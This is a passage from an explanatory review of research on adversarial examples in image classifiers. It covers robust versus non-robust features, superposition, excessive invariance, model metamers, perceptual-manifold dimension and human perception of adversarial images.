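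Two further comments in the Distill exchange offer different explanations for why networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images. One is that robust features leak into the random-label set, an effect Goh measured. Goh compares the 23.5% accuracy from leaked features with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%, so leakage could explain more of its performance than the comparison suggests. Engstrom and colleagues reply that possible leakage was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-label set. They add that the random-label set still shows that networks can learn from images that look mislabelled to people.

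Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when they are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to label all 50,000 training images and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 unaltered images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% test accuracy.

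In another version of the experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels correctly classified 91.04% of handwritten digits.

Wallace explains the Ilyas experiment as distillation, in which a new network learns what a trained network has learned by training on its outputs. The trained network's mistakes carry information about how it classifies. If it labels a horse as a frog because of the green background, the new network can learn from that mistake to associate green with frogs. Adversarial images paired with their target labels are also mistakes of a trained network, so on this view the new network in the experiment learns from them in the same way.

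Engstrom and colleagues agree about the mechanism but deny that it undermines their conclusion. The new network can recognise frogs only if what it learned from the mistakes is useful for recognising frogs, which is what they mean by a useful feature. It also can't be recovering the first network's parameters, since the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs.

For a new network to learn the classes from images labelled by a trained network, the labels must do more than agree with the trained network's answers. The images must also contain something that predicts the classes. Wallace gives a small example that might suggest otherwise, in which a network was trained on 32 points in a plane with random labels. A new network trained on the first network's adversarial examples gave the original label for 23 of the points, although there was no real pattern to learn.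 However, this tested only how well the new network recovered the old labels, not how well it classified new points. Nakkiran's images are better evidence. The attacked network assigned its target label to almost all of them, so they are as consistent with that network's answers as ordinary adversarial images are, yet new networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

### Usefulness under other training methods

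A later challenge concerns what "useful" should mean. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised learning, where a network trains on images with labels. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help under other methods, and they tried three that need no labels:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image
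- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust training sets by matching the internal outputs of a robust or an ordinary network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained a network on each set with each of the four methods, added a simple linear classifier on top, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They then divided that accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original photographs to get the set's relative usefulness. A set's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the four methods.

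| Images | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The non-robust Tiny-ImageNet set scored 0.645 with supervised learning alone, so most of its usefulness disappeared under the other methods. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network similarly gave 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under contrastive learning but only 18.71% under supervised learning. Attacks also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the networks shared a design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in the training images of one class.

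The comparison with a backdoor goes too far, because a planted pattern does not occur in clean test photographs, whereas networks trained on non-robust features classify such photographs well above chance. The low scores also have a simpler explanation. In the non-robust set, an image's label is related only to a faint pattern and not to the visible contents. A method that trains without labels can describe the visible contents instead, so its training objective does little to preserve the pattern. The result therefore shows that these features are hard to find without labels, but they could still be real correlations in the data. It does narrow the original claim, because a pattern can predict the label and still describe the picture's contents poorly.

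Li and colleagues also argue that robust features alone don't make a network robust, and that part of the vulnerability must come from the model. Their evidence is that ordinary supervised networks trained on a robustified CIFAR-10 set kept only 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the methods that don't use labels did even worse.

### Sorting adversarial examples one by one

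If both kinds of adversarial example exist, it would help to know how common each is. Crawford and colleagues propose a measure that can place a single adversarial example between the two. They train four more networks with the same design and method as the attacked one but with different random starting points, and average their class probabilities into one output f̃. The measure is

JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x_source), f̃(x_adv) ) / ρ

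JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The numerator is how far the perturbation moves the four networks' average output. The denominator, ρ, is the average distance between their outputs for an unaltered image from the source class and one from the target class. If that distance is 0.8 for dogs and trucks, a perturbation that moves the output for a dog by 0.76 scores 0.95, and the four networks respond to the altered image almost as they would to a truck. A perturbation that moves it by only 0.04 scores 0.05, which means the weakness is specific to the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call examples with scores near zero "adversarial bugs".

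Besides repeating Nakkiran's learning experiment, they checked the measure with a test based on data augmentation. During training, a program randomly flips, crops, slightly rotates and recolours the images, which encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive these changes. A perturbation that uses such patterns should survive them too. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255, applied the random changes, and recorded the attacked network's answers:

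| Adversarial examples | Keep the target label | Return to the source label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Built not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

A small rotation or crop usually undoes a fault, while an ordinary adversarial example nearly always survives it. Faults seem to occupy narrow regions of the input space, and plots of the loss around individual examples also show this.

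The next table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10, at different ℓ∞ budgets. A dash means Crawford and colleagues give no figure.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |
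| Ordinary, on robustified images | – | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | – | – |

Most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploited faults at the smallest budget, but almost none did at the usual budget of 8/255. Attacks often need a smaller perturbation to reach faults, but once the budget is large enough to alter predictive patterns, a standard attack mostly alters those instead. Training shapes the loss around these patterns, so following the slope of the loss tends to lead to them. With adversarial training, the shift happens at much larger budgets. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share of faults also falls as the budget grows. For an ordinary network, it falls more slowly than on CIFAR-10, and 10.3% of successful attacks still scored below 0.10 at 8/255.

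Sharpness-aware minimisation provides the clearest evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. This training method lowers the worst loss that small changes to the network's parameters can cause, without perturbing the images. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and more than halved the share of low-scoring attacks. Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that altered the predictive patterns themselves. It averaged 0.013 per pixel value with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 with adversarial training. The sharpness-aware method therefore removed faults but left the features as fragile as before.

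Crawford and colleagues use the measure to answer Li and colleagues' argument about robustified images. If networks trained on those images failed because of undefended faults, most successful attacks on them should have low scores. At 8/255, only 9.6% scored below 0.10. This result supports the conclusion that "robust" datasets still contain non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues explain it by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's finding that robust features contain many useful fragile ones, so a dataset can't force a network to use a whole robust feature and ignore the fragile features within it.

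The measure behind all these figures records whether four networks of the same design share a weakness, but it does not directly record whether that weakness corresponds to anything in photographs. A fault that every such network develops would score highly and count as a data feature. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail for some designs and datasets, and that the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum.

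### Superposition

Work from 2025 describes how a shared fault might arise. Networks seem to represent many features as directions in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that if the directions overlap slightly. This is superposition. When a later layer reads off feature j, it gets

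aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. In ordinary images most features are inactive, so the interference stays small. Suppose, though, that fifty features each overlap feature j by 0.1. An attacker who raises the activity of each by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, to the reading for j without touching j itself.

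In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features were active more rarely, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 in one version of the experiment. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. To explain the learning experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, they propose that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

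Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition directly in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of robustness. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's outputs as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as clean images did.

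*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used another measure, the effective number of features, estimated from how evenly activity spreads over an autoencoder's directions. After adversarial training, this number fell by up to 60% in ten-class problems but rose to as much as twice its original value in two-class problems. It tended to rise in larger networks and fall in smaller ones. Robustness therefore doesn't always require less superposition.

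Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism more directly. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. Because the rule is known, they could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer. In 1,000 attempts, they found no adversarial examples for a network with as many internal dimensions as classes. When they restricted the network to fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features.

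Whether these attacks transferred between networks depended on the data. When the inputs were independent, networks arranged their overlapping directions differently in each training run, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in a way that fixed the arrangement, 98% transferred. The attacks exploited how the networks compressed their inputs, a weakness that a network for the same data need not have. Transfer is therefore a weaker test of whether an attack exploits a signal in the data or a fault in the model, because many networks can evidently share a fault if the data lead them all to compress in the same way.

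Stevinson and colleagues found related patterns in image networks with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlaps and the effects of attacks on other classes was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and describe their account as "complementing rather than replacing" the others. Shi, Li and colleagues likewise consider the mechanism established in controlled examples, but its importance in ordinary deep networks unresolved, in their 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

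The superposition and signal hypotheses conflict only on what makes a feature robust. Ilyas and colleagues hold that robustness depends on the data and the perturbation budget, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it. The accounts are otherwise about different questions, since superposition concerns how a network stores features and the other two hypotheses concern whether a perturbation adds evidence about the class.

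*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to combine the accounts using a small network that reconstructs 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stand for robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. The design almost guarantees this outcome, since the attacker's budget was more than four times the typical value of an active weak feature. The experiment illustrates how the accounts could fit together, but it provides little evidence that they do in image classifiers.

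### What a mixed verdict implies

Each hypothesis is true of some adversarial examples, and what researchers should do about an example depends on which one applies. A fault gives a network no information about the class, so removing it should not reduce accuracy. People who disagree about how far classifiers should resemble human vision can still agree that a network should not classify a white square as black because of one mislabelled training image. They can also agree that it should not make errors because of interference between overlapping features, although removing that interference may require a larger network.

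A fragile signal is harder to dismiss than a fault in the model, because a network that ignores it loses evidence that helps classify new photographs. More data and cleaner labels will not remove the signal and may help a network learn it better. Someone has to decide whether the classifier should use it, and could base that decision on human perception. The decision may also depend on where the signal comes from, since a pattern that predicts the class could be an artefact of the camera.

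If Crawford and colleagues' measure is roughly right, this choice affects most standard attacks at the usual budget. But settling it would not make a classifier secure. Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time at the same budget without relying on shared signals, so a network that used only features people approve of could still be attacked through its faults.

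## Too much sensitivity and too much invariance

An adversarial attack changes the network's answer but not people's, whether it uses a signal in the data or a fault in the model. Researchers call this error excessive sensitivity. In the opposite error, called excessive invariance, an image changes enough for people to see a different object, but the network's answer stays the same. Adversarial training targets only excessive sensitivity, and it can make excessive invariance worse.

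### Two ways to disagree with people

Let N(x) be the network's answer for an image x and H(x) the answer people give. Suppose the two agree on x, and someone alters x to make x\*.

- Excessive sensitivity: N(x\*) ≠ N(x), but H(x\*) = H(x)
- Excessive invariance: N(x\*) = N(x), but H(x\*) ≠ H(x)

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out that one image can be both a sensitivity error and an invariance error. If a network labels a picture "goose" but people see a dog, the picture is a sensitivity error relative to a photograph of a dog and an invariance error relative to a photograph of a goose. The two errors can be distinguished only when the original image has to be close to the altered one, as it does under a perturbation budget.

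A budget can be large enough to let an attacker turn one digit into another. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the ink is white (1) and the background is black (0). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker can dim the ink of a 3 to 0.6 and raise the background to 0.4 wherever an 8 has ink and the 3 does not. The result is a grey 8 with slightly uneven strokes, but a network that is robust over the whole budget must still classify it as a 3.

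A smaller budget would exclude this 8, but it would also exclude many harmless changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Moving a 3 sideways by one pixel changes at least 40, because the digit is about 20 rows high and at least two pixels change in each row, at the edges of the stroke. A network that tolerates any 20 changed pixels must therefore get the 5 wrong, and one that tolerates fewer still isn't guaranteed to recognise the shifted 3.

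The same problem arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm changes each of the image's 150,528 values by only about 0.05, and people ignore it.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classifying images. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could classify any image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class.

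### Keeping the answer and changing the picture

To see how much a classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network. It converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, so a program can run it backwards to recover the image. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for ImageNet's classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network misclassified 29.5% of validation images, about as many as a ResNet-18.

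The researchers then combined the class scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They found the same weakness in a ResNet-152, an ordinary network, by adjusting the pixels of one image until its scores matched those of another.

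"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces excessive invariance partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence about the class, so once a few features predict the training labels, using others barely lowers the loss. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers the network ignored when predicting the label, was even more accurate than the network.

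Jacobsen and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows when a second classifier can predict the class from the ignored numbers. To test it, they gave each training digit an extra pixel whose position revealed the correct class, and left that pixel out of the test images. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% without the penalty and 34.7% with it, so it still relied heavily on the pixel even with the penalty.

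### Digits that people relabelled

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance errors than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with human judges. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit to look more like that image, within a limit on the size of the change. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

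An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. The last three columns of the table show how often each network agreed with people on the digits that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a defence that does not use adversarial training, and the ℓ0 attack limits how many pixels change.

| Automated attack | Alterations that succeeded | Undefended network | Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
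|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The middle row is the fairest test of the adversarially trained network, because the other attacks go beyond what it was trained to resist. Its labels matched people's on none of those digits. The percentages come from few images, and the undefended network did poorly too, but every defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than no defence. The larger the budget they used in training, the less often a network's labels matched people's. Even budgets below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to these attacks than an undefended one.

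Mathematical proofs of robustness do not help here. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only about 60% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, which is a mistake if the digit has changed.

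Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images, and Tramèr and colleagues explain this with features that are too robust. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is fairly good evidence for an 8, and an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can hardly change that number, but people would not use it to recognise an 8.

They also give a simple model in which the true class is the sign of a number x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second number x₂ is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the collected data. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of about 99%, but x₂ is the wrong feature to use, because the classifier's answer stays the same when the attacker changes the true class by reversing x₁. Shifting and rotating the training digits, to randomise features that should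 not matter, improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

This argument is stronger against large budgets than against adversarial training in general. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the smaller ℓ∞ budget in the digit experiment. Changes of that size rarely turn one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues warn that defences for a budget of 32/255 may already be too invariant.

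### Geese that look like dogs

Larger changes show that networks are excessively invariant on photographs too. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a very small step changes a network's confidence in a class only along the gradient of that confidence. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, confidence therefore stays almost constant along the other 150,527 independent directions.

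The algorithm starts with one photograph and moves towards another, for example from a goose to a Scottish terrier. At each step, it takes the difference between the current image and the terrier, removes the part that lies along the gradient of the classifier's confidence, and moves a short way along what remains. A small correction then restores any lost confidence. A standard ResNet-50 classified every image on the path as a goose with very high confidence, although the last one clearly looks like a dog.

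They got similar results for every pairing of five photographs from different classes, with both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The network also stayed confident along the straight line from the original photograph to the final image, but its confidence fell quickly just beyond that image. The standard network's final images are much like ordinary adversarial examples, since each is a photograph of a dog with changes that are hard to see. The adversarially trained network was also highly confident across much of the area between one photograph and two such final images, far beyond the size of the changes it was trained to resist, so robustness near the training photographs evidently does not prevent large errors further away.

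### Fooling images

Neural networks classify some images with high confidence even though people see no object in them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such "fooling images" with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm randomly changes a population of images and keeps those that the network assigns to some class with the highest confidence.

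When the program changed pixels independently, a network trained to recognise digits was soon 99.99% confident that images resembling static were digits. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, was harder to fool this way. Its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though it gave at least 99% confidence to images for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When the researchers then used an encoding that tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns, AlexNet's median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

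These patterned images shared features with the objects the network took them for. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Such details may be enough to distinguish a baseball from the other 999 classes, even when the image doesn't look like a baseball. Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the network's confidence slightly, which suggests that it was responding to parts more than to their arrangement. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit network to put fooling images in a separate class, but the algorithm kept finding new images that fooled it.

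Fooling images are a somewhat unfair test, because a standard classifier has no "none of these" option. Reznik and colleagues note that it is trained to tell objects apart, not to tell objects from non-objects. They therefore made images that people classify consistently but robust networks classify differently from one another, and the networks' labels still often differed from people's. Even without a "none" option, though, a network could spread its probability over many classes, so the task does not force it to be 99% confident in one.

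### Model metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same yellow. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same outputs as a natural image at a chosen layer of a network. If people can't recognise it, the network has an invariance that people lack.

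To make one, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the layer's outputs closer to its outputs for the natural image. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its outputs matched the original's far better than those of unrelated photographs did and the network put it in the same class as the original. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories.

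People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers. For ten standard networks, recognition fell towards chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Training on much larger datasets, training without labels and training that reduces reliance on texture did not solve the problem. Speech recognition networks had the same weakness, with metamers that sounded like noise.

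Adversarial training helped considerably, and training with random noise of the same size did not. This is compatible with the digit experiments, which tested a network's final answer to changes near the edge of a large budget. Feather and colleagues compared internal outputs and used much smaller budgets relative to the images. Adversarial training can therefore make a network ignore less of what people see overall, but also ignore some particular changes that matter to them.

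However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between the two was 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. A network can correctly label every image that people can't tell from a photograph of a cat, and still label as "cat" many images in which people see no cat.

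Other networks usually also failed to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Many of these invariances therefore seem to be specific to one network rather than required by the task. People might have individual invariances too, but this method cannot make metamers for a person because it requires access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues think these network-specific invariances are avoidable, because changes to training and design reduced them.

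### The dimension of a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues' geometric explanation of adversarial examples, introduced earlier, is about how large these sets of images are. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as all the images that the network confidently assigns to that class:

PM(c) = { x ∈ [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here D is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from this set, Salvatore and colleagues start with a noise image and repeatedly move it in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class. They reset any value that leaves the allowed range to the nearest limit, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

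Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. This measure gives only a lower bound for the networks, because a reliable estimate in many dimensions needs too many samples.

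| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

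Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

To support their claim that such a large set lies close to every other image, they use a toy model in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

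where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius counts. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

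If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images should be further from those manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and similar trends on ImageNet. The search covered a squared distance close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for those with the lowest. Searches that began from photographs covered slightly shorter distances but gave much the same ranking.

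Most of the samples looked like noise, except for some from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. For one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people could recognise a horse, a dog and a deer. The participation ratios for these classes were 140, 133 and 80, respectively.

### Whether the comparison is like for like

The figure of ten is for photographs only, whereas 3,060 is for any image that gets a confident answer. The human equivalent of the larger figure would cover every image that people confidently call a cat, including drawings, cats in unnatural colours and cats surrounded by static. Suppose someone puts a 112 by 112 photograph of a cat in the middle of a 224 by 224 image and fills the rest with random noise. People would still see a cat. If the values in the photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and vary equally in 20 directions, the noise raises the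 participation ratio from 20 to about 500. This is still far below 130,000, but it shows that measuring only photographs greatly understates the human figure.

In the strict mathematical sense, the dimensions do not differ. A network's probabilities change continuously, so a probability above 0.9 stays above 0.9 under any sufficiently small change to the image. The manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. The same is true of people if they still see a cat after tiny changes to every pixel. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a set of samples spreads out, which depends on the sampling method.

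The samples' participation ratio depends heavily on where the searches start. Random noise has a ratio of 3,072, and for an ordinary network the search moves it only a tiny distance, so the samples keep nearly all of its variation. If the searches started from plain-coloured images, which vary in only three directions, and moved equally short distances, the ratio would be close to three.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and obtained about the same dimension for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. They regard this as a sign of severe misalignment, but it also suggests that dimension is a poor measure of what the network has learned about bedrooms.

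The search method matters as well as the starting point. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Whitaker also adjusted images to match a text description according to CLIP. Adjusting the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. They also built each image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers together, with small random shifts and added noise. This gave recognisable volcanoes and street scenes. Images of both kinds can therefore match a description according to CLIP, and a search from noise does not show how common each kind is.

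The noise images still show that the network disagrees with people, no matter how someone found them. Feather and colleagues similarly argue that uneven sampling of metamers could distort comparisons between networks but can't explain why people fail to recognise the images. However, the sampling does not support the estimate of how much larger the network's set of images is than the human one.

A fairer comparison would explore the human set directly. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) alter a photograph step by step, using each person's responses to decide how far to go next. The person sees the original and the altered image, then one of them again, and says which it was. This locates the point at which a change becomes noticeable. The experiment covered three directions from each of three layers of a network, a tiny fraction of the thousands of directions in which an image can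 be changed. It measured whether people notice a difference, not whether they would name a different object, though the method allows either task.

### Whether dimension causes fragility

The link between dimension and robustness across the 18 networks is partly built into the method. If a small change turns noise into a confident "cat", the search stops early and the samples keep the high dimension of the noise. If small changes alter a network's answer for noise, they probably alter its answer for photographs too, which is what low robust accuracy means. Dimension, distance and robust accuracy may therefore all reflect how steeply the network's scores change with its input, and the two confirmed predictions are not independent evidence for the geometric explanation.

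The toy model doesn't isolate the effect of dimension either. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30 to match their estimate of an ordinary network's volume. With a radius of only 1, their formula gives a squared distance of about 468 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, not much less than the 510 for a ten-dimensional one. High dimension brings the ellipsoid close to other images only if the ellipsoid is also large. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the largest ℓ2 distance that a budget of 8/255 allows.

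The dimension of the set does not by itself determine robustness, as we can see from a classifier with a much simpler task than recognizing objects. Suppose it sorts photographs into light and dark by their average brightness and assigns over 90% confidence to "light" when the average exceeds 0.6. The search would raise each value of a noise image by about 0.1, and the samples would still vary in almost all 3,072 directions. But if light photographs average at least 0.7 and dark ones at most 0.3, an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 could not change how any photograph is classified. People would also agree that the samples are light.

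One of the 18 networks is also evidence that robustness doesn't strictly require human-like dimension. It had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and its samples were unrecognisable. Robustness close to that of people may still require a large reduction in dimension, but no network has reached that level of robustness, so the comparison can't test this.

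Adversarial training is another possible common cause, since it could raise robust accuracy and reduce the spread of the samples without either causing the other. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce dimension. A more direct test would be to train networks to reject noise-like images without using adversarial examples, check that their manifolds had shrunk under several sampling methods, and measure their robust accuracy. If robust accuracy did not rise, the high dimension would seem more likely to be a symptom of fragility than its cause.

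## What people see in adversarial images

Researchers usually assume that an adversarial perturbation doesn't change how people label an image. Several groups have tested this by showing people adversarial images, and found that people are much harder to mislead than networks. Estimates of how much harder vary widely, partly because the groups gave people different tasks.

### Ways of asking people

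Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat until a network labels it "dog". If people can look at it for as long as they like, nearly all of them will say it shows a cat. To detect a weaker influence from the perturbation, an experimenter can flash the photograph for a fraction of a second, so that people make more errors. The experimenter can also show two perturbed copies and ask which looks more like a dog. Since "cat" is not a possible answer, even a slight influence can affect the choice. Some experimenters instead tell people that a machine gave the picture a surprising label and ask them to guess the label, which people can do without seeing a dog.

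People can notice a perturbation without mistaking what the image shows, as when they see speckles on a cat but still recognize the cat. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested whether people notice perturbations by asking 330 of them to judge which of 50 images contained one, at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

In all the experiments below, participants chose from a list instead of describing the images freely, so someone who saw none of the listed objects usually still had to pick one. Guessing between two labels gives 50% agreement with a network, and a participant can beat that by using a cue as crude as colour.

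### Brief glances

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further visual processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make perturbations that might work on people, the researchers attacked ten networks at once and put a layer in front of each that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People could see these changes, but given enough time they would still generally name the original object.

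A visible perturbation might cause errors simply by making the picture less clear. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the photograph. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, and people made fewer errors with them than with the original perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which this difference was between 4 and 9 percentage points.

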